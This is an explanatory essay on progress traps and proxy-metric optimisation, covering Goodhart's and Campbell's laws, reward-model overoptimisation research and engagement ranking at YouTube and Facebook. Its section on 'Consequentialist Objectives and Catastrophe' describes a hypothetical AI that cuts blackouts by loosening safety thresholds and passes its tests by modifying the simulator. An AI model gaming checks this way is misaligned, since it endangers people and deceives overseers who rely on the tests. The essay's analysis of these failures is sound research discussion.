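# Progress traps in technology: how optimising a proxy metric causes harms its designers did not foresee

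## What a progress trap is and what a proxy metric has to do with it

A progress trap is a technology that succeeds by its own measure, causes serious harm outside that measure, and is hard to give up once people know about the harm. The historian and novelist Ronald Wright popularised the term with a Stone Age example. Canongate's page for his book *A Short History of Progress* quotes his line that hunters who learnt to kill two mammoths instead of one had made progress, while those who learnt to drive a herd of 200 over a cliff "had made too much". In *Ronald Wright: Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?*, Wright (2019) says that these hunters killed game faster than it could breed, lived well for a while, and then starved.

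Archaeologists still disagree about how much hunting and how much a changing climate contributed to the mammoth's extinction, so the example works better as an illustration than as proof. Each improvement in method gave the hunters more meat at the time, which fed more people. By the time the herds thinned out, there were too many people for the old way of hunting to feed. According to Wright, most of the survivors became farmers.

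### Where the term comes from

The phrase is older than Wright's book. In May 1975 a newspaper in Florence, Alabama, ran an Associated Press report headlined "Brazil Caught in Jaws of Progress Trap", about a government torn between economic development and the health of its environment. In 1989 the German statistician Walter Krämer applied the word *Fortschrittsfalle* (progress trap) to medicine in a series for *Der Spiegel* and in the subtitle of his book *Die Krankheit des Gesundheitswesens*.

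Krämer argued that medicine suffers from its successes. In a later lecture, *Hippokrates und Sisyphus* (2002), he explained that most new treatments do something that was impossible before. They seldom replace an older treatment at a lower price, so each one adds a new demand, and no health system can pay for all of them. Nor would anyone go back to the medicine of the past. He proposed, as a joke, that hospitals offer care at the 1950 price of 8 marks a day, with the equipment and knowledge of 1950, and wondered whether anyone would accept.

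Daniel O'Leary's separate study of the behaviour behind progress traps dates from 1990, and a book followed in 2007. According to the blog *escaping the progress trap*, he did the study at Concordia University in Montreal. O'Leary argues that people and institutions fixate on technical tools that serve short-term interests, and he links this habit to the analytical thinking that some researchers associate with the left half of the brain. Brain research is a narrow basis for explaining so much history, and it is uncertain how far his study influenced later writers.

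Wright popularised the term in the 2004 Massey Lectures, a series that Canadian radio broadcasts each year. He defines it as "a chain of successes which, upon reaching a certain scale, leads to disaster". After the hunters, he discusses the Sumerians, whose irrigation made their fields salty, then the Greeks and Romans, who wore out their soils, and the Maya. The outcome is not inevitable. Egypt and China lasted longer, which he attributes to abundant topsoil and to farming that worked with natural cycles.

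Wright argues that scale and a lack of political will turn success into a trap. A method that works for one valley fails when a whole civilisation depends on it, and the people in charge will not accept the losses that stopping would bring. Pique Newsmagazine's *Traps of progress*, a column on one of his lectures, describes people without the resources or the political will to solve the problems that follow. Wright told Common Dreams (2013) that the two biggest obstacles to change were "entrenched political and economic interests" and a failure of imagination.

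Peter Foster, a hostile reviewer at the *National Post*, answered that Wright did not understand economies and that markets are sustainable by nature. His argument has some merit when a resource has an owner and a price. When copper runs short, its price rises and buyers look for a substitute. The argument is much less convincing for a wild herd that nobody owns, or for a field where salt takes generations to show.

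None of Wright's traps needs a proxy metric. The hunters wanted meat and got it, and the Sumerians wanted grain and got it for a long time. Both pursued what they wanted directly rather than a number that stood in for it.

### What the metric adds

The interpretation in terms of metrics came later. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024), an essay on what people mean by progress, argues explicitly that societies pursue "a narrow set of metrics", mostly of economic and military growth, and that this pursuit tends to damage whatever those metrics leave out. In one of the essay's examples, people live longer while many measures of their quality of life are declining.

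The essay is a work of advocacy, and the harms it lists have different kinds of causes. Thalidomide, a drug that doctors prescribed for morning sickness, killed or deformed thousands of babies. The harm came from the drug's effect on the foetus, and a better definition of progress would probably not have prevented it without better testing. In other cases, the choice of metric did contribute to the harm. Three terms help to distinguish these cases.

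A *goal* is what the designers or the public want from a technology, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity that they use in place of the goal. *Optimisation* means that people or a learning algorithm repeatedly choose whatever raises a given number.

Suppose the editor of a news site wants to publish useful articles but cannot measure usefulness, so she counts clicks. This is sensible at first, because readers do click more on articles that help them. Every week she keeps the kinds of headline that drew the most clicks and drops the rest. Some of these headlines drew clicks because the article was useful, and others because they promised something the article did not contain. She cannot tell the two apart by counting clicks, and a false promise takes less work to write than a good article. After a year the site gets more clicks but serves its readers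 worse, which nobody there wanted.

Two observations from the 1970s describe this pattern. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made one of them in 1975 while discussing British monetary policy. Economists had used figures from the 1960s to estimate how the quantity of money moved with incomes and interest rates, and the authorities hoped to control the quantity of money through those two variables. After the banking reforms of 1971, the relationship broke down. Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The best-known wording came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

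Campbell's law comes from the evaluation of social programmes. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more weight an indicator carries in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. He cited police departments that had lowered the crime rate by recording offences as less serious ones. He also cited a company in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' test scores, and which had taught the children the answers to particular test questions.

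Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's, though people often treat the two as one. Goodhart described a loss of information, in which the Bank could no longer learn from its equation what it used to, while Campbell described damage to the activity being measured. A central bank can look for another equation, but a child who spent the year on test answers has missed the year's lessons. Campbell's kind of damage matters more for progress traps. Neither law covers whether people can turn back, and a bad metric is a trap only if turning back is difficult.

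### A test in four parts

A proxy metric has led to a progress trap when all of these hold:

1. **The technology met its metric.** A product that misses its own target is a plain failure, and its makers usually drop it.
2. **Serious harm fell outside the metric.** People lost their health, their livelihood or something of similar weight, and the number did not register the loss.
3. **Pursuit of the metric caused the harm.** With a different metric, or less pressure on this one, there would have been less of it.
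4. **Withdrawal is costly.** Users, firms or states have come to depend on the technology, so that giving it up hurts them at once.

Harm has to be measured as carefully as success, as an example from Krämer's lecture shows. If everybody with less than 500 euros in their pocket has to leave a lecture hall, and the limit is then lowered to 50, more people stay and the average falls, although nobody has become poorer. Medicine, he argued, does the same to the average health of the living, because it keeps alive people who would have died. Germany had more than 300 kidney patients per million inhabitants and England barely 100, because, he said, hardly any English kidney patient lived to 60. Anyone who measured harm by the average health of survivors would count dialysis as a disaster. The strain on budgets is real, but Krämer himself stressed that the sicker population he describes is largely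 a sign that treatment works.

How hard a technology is to withdraw changes over time. Ramapo College's *Behavioral Progress Traps* (2011) asks the reader to imagine New York or Los Angeles without electricity or petrol for a month. A century earlier, both were luxuries, and people had alternatives that they later gave up. Leaded petrol took a hundred years to disappear from the world's petrol stations. A technology that fails this part of the test in its first year can therefore pass it by its twentieth, even if the technology itself hasn't changed.

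### Side effects, misuse, externalities and social traps

Several older ideas overlap with the progress trap, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease, and the Consilience Project cites estimates of tens of thousands of unnecessary deaths. Its maker, Merck, took it off the market in 2004, and patients moved to other painkillers. This was a terrible side effect but an ordinary one, because the harm came from the drug's chemistry and patients could do without the drug.

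In deliberate misuse, the harm comes from a purpose that the designers did not share, as when a swindler uses the telephone to find victims. Misuse is harder to separate from a progress trap when optimisation adds to the harm. A government agency that plants false stories on a social network is misusing the network. If the network then spreads those stories widely because they draw clicks, the harm from that wider spread comes from optimising for clicks.

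Economists call a cost an *externality* when it falls on people who are not party to the decision or the sale. Factory smoke is an externality whether or not the factory optimises a proxy. A progress trap can injure the person who chose the product, in which case there may be no externality. The Consilience Project uses the word more loosely, for almost any harmful side effect. It counts the harm from Vioxx as an externality, even though it fell on the patients who took the drug.

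The closest related idea is the social trap, which John Platt introduced to psychologists in *Social Traps* (1973). Platt and his colleagues at the University of Michigan started from a finding of behaviourist psychology, that quick consequences shape behaviour far more than slow ones. They defined a social trap as behaviour that brings a reward in the short run and a penalty in the long run, or a reward for the individual and a penalty for the group. The standard example is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's common pasture, where every owner gains by adding another cow, but together they destroy the grass.

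Wright's hunters were plainly in a social trap as well as a progress trap, but either can occur without the other. Platt counted smoking and overeating as one-person traps, and neither needs a new technology or a metric. Conversely, a company that optimises a bad metric can harm its users while doing very well itself in the long run, so it never suffers the penalty that Platt's definition requires.

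Platt is most helpful in explaining why a harmful technology is hard to give up. He called the opposite of a trap a *fence*, meaning an immediate penalty that keeps people from doing something with a long-run benefit. Giving up a harmful technology fits this definition because the loss comes now and the gain later. The size of the penalty depends on institutions. Platt thought Hardin had made his herders stupider than real ones, because societies have long used licences, bag limits and closed seasons to protect a shared stock. But he admitted that the international whaling body of his day had no power to restrain the Soviet and Japanese fleets.

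### A trap without a proxy, and a proxy failure without a trap

Nuclear weapons are a progress trap, but optimising a proxy metric did not cause it. Strategic Foresight Group's *Ronald Wright, Short History of Progress* recounts how Wright traces explosive technology from the firecracker through the cannon and the high-explosive shell to the atomic bomb, and concludes that being able to blow up the world is too much progress. The bomb did what its makers wanted, but it also left every country exposed to a war that none could survive intact. No state that has the weapon can easily give it up while its rivals keep theirs.

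Platt explains this last difficulty with a party game invented by the economist Martin Shubik. The host auctions a dollar, and the two highest bidders must both pay their bids, but only the higher bidder gets the dollar. Once the bidding passes a dollar, both continue only to avoid losing more. In one trial with play money, the price reached four dollars before the players tired of it. Platt borrowed the game theorist Anatol Rapoport's comparison of the bidders to the United States and the Soviet Union, which were raising their bids by ten billion dollars at a time.

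A proxy metric may well explain why nuclear arsenals grew so large. Governments want security and count warheads, and the Consilience Project lists military growth as a narrow metric. But the proxy does not explain the basic danger, which comes from the bomb working as intended. A government that could measure its own security perfectly would still have had to face a rival with the bomb.

The opposite case would be a hospital that judges its emergency department by the time between a patient's arrival at the door and first contact with a doctor. Because the clock starts at the door, staff leave patients waiting outside in ambulances. The figures improve, but a patient dies in the queue, and the hospital scraps the target within the month. This is a clear proxy failure, because the department met its metric by causing serious harm that the metric didn't measure. The hospital needed only a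 memo to withdraw the target, but withdrawal would have been much harder after ten years of tying budgets, bonuses and its public ranking to that number.

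## How pushing a measure up can push the goal down

Optimising a metric can damage the goal even when the metric measures part of that goal perfectly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the staff of a news site divide ten units of effort between the appeal of the headlines, x, and the quality of the articles, y. The value to readers is √x + √y, but the editor measures only the headlines, so her metric is √x. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first hour of work on a headline improves it more than the tenth.

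| x (headlines) | y (articles) | Metric: √x | True value: √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

As effort moves from articles to headlines, the metric rises at every step. True value also rises at first, because the headlines were dull and work on them does more good than the same work on the articles. When each gets 5 units of effort, an extra unit adds the same value to either. After that, each unit moved takes more value from the articles than it adds to the headlines, and when the headlines get all 10 units, readers are much worse off than at the start.

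Between (5, 5) and (8, 2) the site gets worse, but readers are still better off than they were originally. If the editor surveyed them at this stage and compared the answers with last year's, she would find an improvement and carry on. The last unit, from (9, 1) to (10, 0), does the most damage, adding 0.16 to the metric and taking 0.84 off the true value.

### What happens to the qualities nobody measures

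*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The machine raises the proxy gradually until it can raise it no further.

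If this process settles, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not yet have settled.

Driving an attribute to its floor is not always a disaster. The articles on the news site cannot get worse than zero, so true value never drops below 3.16, and a site that began with all its effort in the articles would end with the value it started with. A loss is guaranteed only if two more conditions hold. First, going far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to ensure this. Second, at least one attribute the proxy doesn't mention must have a floor so low that life becomes very bad before the attribute reaches it.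 The person then ends up worse off whichever attributes the proxy mentions and however the machine searches. The lower the floor, the greater the possible loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy includes only two of them. In their calculation, total value rises, levels off and then falls as the recommender optimises the proxy, and all six possible pairs of attributes eventually lead to a loss.

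How far this applies outside the model depends on whether the qualities compete. Fixing a broken search box on the news site might bring more clicks and better-informed readers at once. The theorem also describes a machine that optimises a fixed proxy to the end, whereas an editor can stop at (5, 5) if she can tell she is there.

### Four routes to failure

Competition for effort is one of several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a metric and its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

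In the *regressional* kind, selecting for a high score on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Height is only imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidates are on average less good than their height suggests. Similarly, suppose ability accounts for three quarters of the variance in exam marks and luck for the rest, and both are normally distributed. Pupils who score 20 points above the average are then only about 15 points better than average. The school can allow for this by discounting the marks, and picking the top scorers is still its best policy.

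Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because every inexact measure has some error. But the effect only makes the goal rise more slowly than the metric; it does not make the goal fall. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that such irreducible error is irrelevant to Goodhart's law, whose name suggests things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection is fair, at least for progress traps, which require serious harm and not just a disappointing return.

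*Extremal* failure begins when selection pushes a measure beyond the range where anyone has checked that it tracks the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk, though a coach extrapolating from ordinary tall basketball players would have expected him to excel. The editor makes the same mistake if she concludes from the good months between (2, 8) and (5, 5) that better headlines always serve her readers. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional error because data from the normal range may contain no sign of the change.

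In a *causal* failure, someone changes the metric by some means other than advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise marks by altering the register, without teaching anyone anything. This can also happen to honest, well-informed people. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills. Once there are enough windmills, they slow the wind, and the model is no longer accurate.

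*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own aims. Job applicants learn which keywords a company's screening software looks for and put them in their CVs, whether or not they have the skills. The best-known story is about British officials in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, until people started breeding cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this situation "supposed", and it is safer to treat the story as a fable. They place Campbell's law under this heading, so the Texarkana company from the previous section is another example.

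The routes often occur together, but they need different remedies. Discounting the score corrects regressional error but does little against applicants who pad their CVs, since they will adapt to the new rule as they did to the old one.

### Why the tails decide how bad it gets

A simple model can show when a metric still serves its goal under pressure. The model is M = G + ξ, where M is the metric, G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) represent optimisation by looking only at cases where M exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold as far as it will go. They define four outcomes.

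| Outcome | Link between metric and goal among the top scorers | Average goal among the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Persists | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to nothing | Still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Falls to its minimum |

The outcome depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, which describe how often the goal and the discrepancy take extreme values. Adult height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are far more than ten times as rich as the average.

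If a school awards prizes for the highest recorded marks out of 100, and the only errors are a few points of generosity or severity, the winners will mostly be very good pupils. But if the clerk also occasionally types a stray digit in front of a mark, so that 62 becomes 762, every mark above 100 is a typing error, and the pupils who have one are of about average ability. Raising the bar for a prize from 90 to 101 would then replace the good pupils with average ones. If the clerk makes this mistake mostly on the untidy papers of weak pupils, the winners will be worse than average.

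The mathematics follows the same pattern. When goal and discrepancy both have normal distributions, which are light-tailed, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the average goal among cases with M > m grows in proportion to m:

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the discrepancy, and c is their covariance, which is zero if they are independent. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is 0.8, so raising the threshold by 10 points raises the average goal by about 8. In this benign case, the metric is almost useless for telling which of the very top scorers are better, but they are all very good.

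The outcome changes when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already studied the case in which goal and discrepancy are independent. They showed that if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, metric and goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the metric. They called this result strong, but it is milder than the condition in the table, which requires the goal to sink to its minimum. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's terms, a light-tailed goal with an independent, heavy-tailed discrepancy gives the weak outcome. The extreme scores come from the discrepancy, so selecting for them leaves the goal roughly unchanged.

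Majka and El-Mhamdi then dropped the assumption of independence and constructed a case of the strong outcome. The goal has a light-tailed distribution with an average of 1, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low. In one version of their formula, the average goal among cases above a threshold m shrinks roughly as 1/m², so it is about a hundredth at a threshold of 10. A somewhat lighter tail on the discrepancy makes the decline faster, the reverse of what happens when the goal and discrepancy are independent. The example proves that the strong outcome is possible, but it relies on a particular form of dependence that they chose for the purpose. They call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are.

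Because of these tails, it also matters who does the optimising. The best article on a news site may be several times as useful as a decent one, while a lurid headline may draw a thousand times the usual clicks. An editor choosing among ten headlines will seldom come across one that extreme, but software choosing among ten million usually will.

### The reward-model experiments of 2022

The best-known measurements of a goal rising and then falling as a proxy is optimised come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A *reward model* is trained to predict which answers people will approve of, and developers use its scores to train another model. The paper studies how far a developer can raise those scores before the other model's answers get worse.

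Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which served as proxies. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model itself, step by step, towards answers with higher proxy scores.

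With both methods, the gold score at first rose with the proxy's score and later fell while the proxy's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of difference between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

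R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α reflects how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best point loses the whole gain. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d), which declines more gently after its peak. The researchers had proposed the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

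Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score and reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more. The researchers also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance from that point, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

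If independent, normally distributed noise had been the only problem, the gold score would have risen more slowly than the proxy score but would never have fallen. Because it did fall, the errors must have had some other distribution, or one of the other routes must have contributed.

The "true" score in these experiments also came from a model, so they measured how a small model diverges from a larger one of the same family. Any error that both models shared, but people did not, would have gone unnoticed. The language models belonged to the GPT-3 series, which is now several generations old. The general shape of the curve has held up better than its specific numbers would if applied to current systems.

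Later theoretical work made the penalty for moving away from the starting model look even less reliable. Majka and El-Mhamdi report a 2024 proof that if the reward has a heavy tail, the model can always behave in a way that gets an arbitrarily high proxy score with a small penalty while its true reward is low. In that case, staying close to the starting model doesn't guarantee a high true reward, because a rare answer with an extreme score hardly changes the model's average behaviour.

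### The case for optimising less

If the goal peaks and then declines, it would seem sensible to stop early. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for very capable AI systems this is a matter of safety and not only of quality. Their argument has six premises:

1. The objective scores outcomes and ignores the means. They call such an objective *consequentialist*.
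2. The designers fix it in advance, and it only approximates what they want.
3. The AI knows its environment well enough to find the course of action with the highest score.
4. Almost every outcome that an AI could aim for is worthless or worse, so pursuing an arbitrary objective with great skill turns out much worse than acting at random.
5. Whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about whether a different one is.
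6. Any particular good outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designers have to convey a great many acceptable ones.

The fourth premise sounds odd, but Marklund and colleagues explain it with the example of a robot. Under an untrained, random controller, the robot falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would be dangerous because it would be competent enough to rearrange the world to suit that objective, and hardly any such arrangement would be fit for people to live in.

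From these premises they derive the minimum amount of information that a safe objective must contain. The minimum is D/p, where p is the highest probability with which a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. They illustrate the risk with an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on power cuts and passed simulation tests. The AI reduces the number of power cuts by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and passes the tests by modifying the simulator. Designers can't rule out all such tricks in advance, though they can rule out each one once they know of it.

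The minimum depends heavily on the values put into the formula. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, on a scale where pursuing an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001, and p is one in a million. The formula then gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no great obstacle. Marklund and colleagues get far larger amounts because they treat an outcome as the complete record of what the AI will observe. Specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and they think the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

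The fifth premise is the most doubtful, because preferences do generalise. Someone who objects to one blackout objects to the next. Marklund and colleagues address this with a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and they argue that the information needed is still enormous. But their argument assumes that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. If "the lights stay on" counts as one group, a capable AI could nearly always reach some outcome in it, so the minimum information needed would shrink.

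Their more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an AI with limited capability. However few bits of information the designers can convey, some proxy will do better than the untrained baseline at some level of optimisation pressure. The only substantial condition is that some of the equally promising untrained behaviours may turn out better than others. So a flawed proxy can stay useful if the AI's capability is limited. But the theorem doesn't cover every flawed proxy, and it doesn't show how to find the right level of pressure.

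In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. Developers cannot fully express what they want, and training does not fully deliver even what they express, because models, data and computing power are finite. Since nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should not simply keep optimising until they reach it. They also consider it plausible that strong Goodhart effects are the default under heavy optimisation. Majka and El-Mhamdi's tail results do not support that claim, since they found a benign outcome in the normal case and a strong Goodhart effect only in a case they had constructed. The argument from the unknown breaking point is more convincing, and it needs no assumption about defaults.

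An editor so afraid of overdoing it that she never leaves (2, 8) misses the improvement available at (5, 5). Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early has the same drawback for AI, and they leave open how to reduce the risk without giving up capability.

### When a proxy serves well

Most people routinely rely on proxies without coming to harm. A thermostat measures the temperature at one point in a house as a proxy for the comfort of everyone inside, and this usually works well. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers metrics useful for measuring systems and motivating people, and blames naive use for the distortions they can cause.

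In a 2023 paper published with replies from other researchers, John and co-authors made the much broader claim that proxy failure recurs in biology, markets and institutions. If a similar pressure exists in such different places, better management alone is unlikely to remove it. But even a varied collection of failures does not show how often proxies fail, because few people write about measures that keep working.

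A thermostat works partly because it heats a room to 20 degrees and then switches off. A device that pushed the temperature reading as high as possible would soon be dangerous. Proxies are safest when they are optimised only within the range where someone has compared them with the goal. *Embedded Agency* makes this point about typical outputs, which avoid extremal failure, while optimising too hard leads outside the typical range.

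Optimising hard can work with a metric that has frequent small errors, but not with one that has rare enormous errors, even if the second is more accurate on average. For it to work, the people being measured must also have little to gain from manipulating the metric, or little power to do so. A household gains nothing by fooling its thermostat, but this condition is much harder to meet once a salary or a school's funding depends on a number.

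Finally, the qualities that the metric leaves out must not compete with it, or someone must protect them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Keeping these attributes constant is difficult because there are many of them and nobody has written them down.

Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At (2, 8), an extra unit of effort is worth twice as much in the headlines as in the articles, so the editor is right to measure headlines for the time being. At (5, 5) she should stop, and if she has overshot, she should measure the articles instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions lead to steady improvement under three conditions. The machine must not waste resources, the person must always pick the attributes that matter most at the moment, and the machine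 must change the world slowly enough for the person to notice and react.

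## How social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement

Social media software makes the same kind of choice as the editor of the news site, but separately for each user, every time that user opens the app. Its metric is *engagement*, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Nobody can observe how much a post is worth to the person reading it, so companies predict these actions instead and show the posts with the highest predictions first.

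### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

Meta, which owns Facebook, has outlined how it ranks posts from the friends, groups and pages a user follows. The system first gathers every recent post the user could see, except those it has flagged for breaking the rules. YouTube has far too many videos to score each one, so it first narrows them down with a rougher method. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* quotes a paper in which YouTube's engineers describe one neural network that picks candidates and a second that ranks them.

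The system then predicts what the user would do with each candidate. Facebook has more than 100 prediction models for this, which draw on thousands of signals, such as how often the user has commented on videos and how long other people looked at the post. To combine the predictions into a single ranking, such a system multiplies the chance of each action by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total.

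In an invented example with only two actions, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 1% | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.25 |
| Provoking | 4% | 3% | 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 15 = 0.49 |

The provoking post ranks well ahead, although fewer people react to it. Out of 100 readers, the calm post gets ten likes and one comment, while the provoking post gets four likes and three comments. Their order depends on the weight given to a comment. At a weight of 3 the two posts tie, and at 2 the calm post scores higher, by 0.12 to 0.10. The company therefore decides which post the same readers see first when it sets the weight.

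The system records what people do with the posts it shows them and retrains its models on those records. The provocative post is now at the top, where more people see it and comment on it, and the models get better at recognising posts like it. People who write posts can also see which ones do well.

The company chooses new weights by *A/B test*, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares a metric. Suppose one group gets a comment weight of 2 and the other a weight of 15. The second group sees the provoking post first and writes more comments. If the company's metric is the number of comments, it will keep the weight of 15, even if nobody involved wants more arguments.

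Meta says it combines many predictions because "no one prediction is a perfect gauge" of a post's value. Combining them helps if their errors are unrelated, because when one model overrates a post, the others seldom will. It helps much less with a post that starts a quarrel, because people comment on it, share it and spend time reading the replies, so all of those predictions go up together.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

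Until March 2012, YouTube recommended videos largely by the number of clicks they got. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares this to recommending a television programme because many people had flipped past it while changing channels. A video could get clicks with a misleading title or picture and lose its viewers within seconds. That month, YouTube made watch time the main signal and clicks a secondary one.

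In a post later that year, YouTube told video makers that it favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched next, rather than simply long videos. Padding a video could therefore backfire if bored viewers left, and shortening it so that people watched a larger share of it would not help either. YouTube then applied the same principle to its search results.

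Cristos Goodrow of YouTube remembered the switch as frightening, because the whole company had been working to increase views and was now going to reduce them on purpose. He told Businessworld that views fell by almost 20% in a day. Watch time made its second-largest jump ever, and most of the videos with misleading titles and pictures began to disappear. Years later, the company was still reporting watch time growth of 50% a year, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*.

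Watch time was a better proxy than clicks, since a viewer who leaves after ten seconds has probably not found what the title promised. But the evidence that the change had made viewers happier was mostly watch time itself, because YouTube reasoned that people who watched more must be happier with what they had found. It also mentioned that longer viewing brought in more revenue, and that the average household still spent several hours a day watching television. Watch time counts an hour that a viewer later regrets the same as an hour spent learning to repair a bicycle.

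Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube were saying that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A more specific accusation, that the recommendations led people step by step towards political extremes, has held up less well. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point to later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or through links on other sites. By 2019 YouTube was planning a metric for the quality of watch time, and it now also counts what it calls "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos that they rate highly in surveys. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend revising a proxy in this way as its faults appear, though seven years passed between YouTube's first revision and its plan for the second.

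### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its metric in January 2018, saying it aimed to improve users' wellbeing. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would favour posts that started conversations, such as a friend's request for advice or a news article that people wanted to discuss. He said Facebook would continue to demote posts that goaded people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passive watching was worse for people than contact with friends. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

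The company had a second reason, which it publicised less. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described it in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and employees feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook therefore built a point system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted these points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

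By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful. Yet when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

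That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook. One of his company's most successful posts was a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. A comment criticising BuzzFeed could earn the same 30 points as one comforting a friend, before the multiplier for closeness. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own data scientists took his complaint seriously and wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

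In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and attributed the rise to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative has a motive to blame Facebook. But if they are right, the change in weights affected what people wrote as well as how Facebook ranked it, so even users who never commented would have seen angrier posts.

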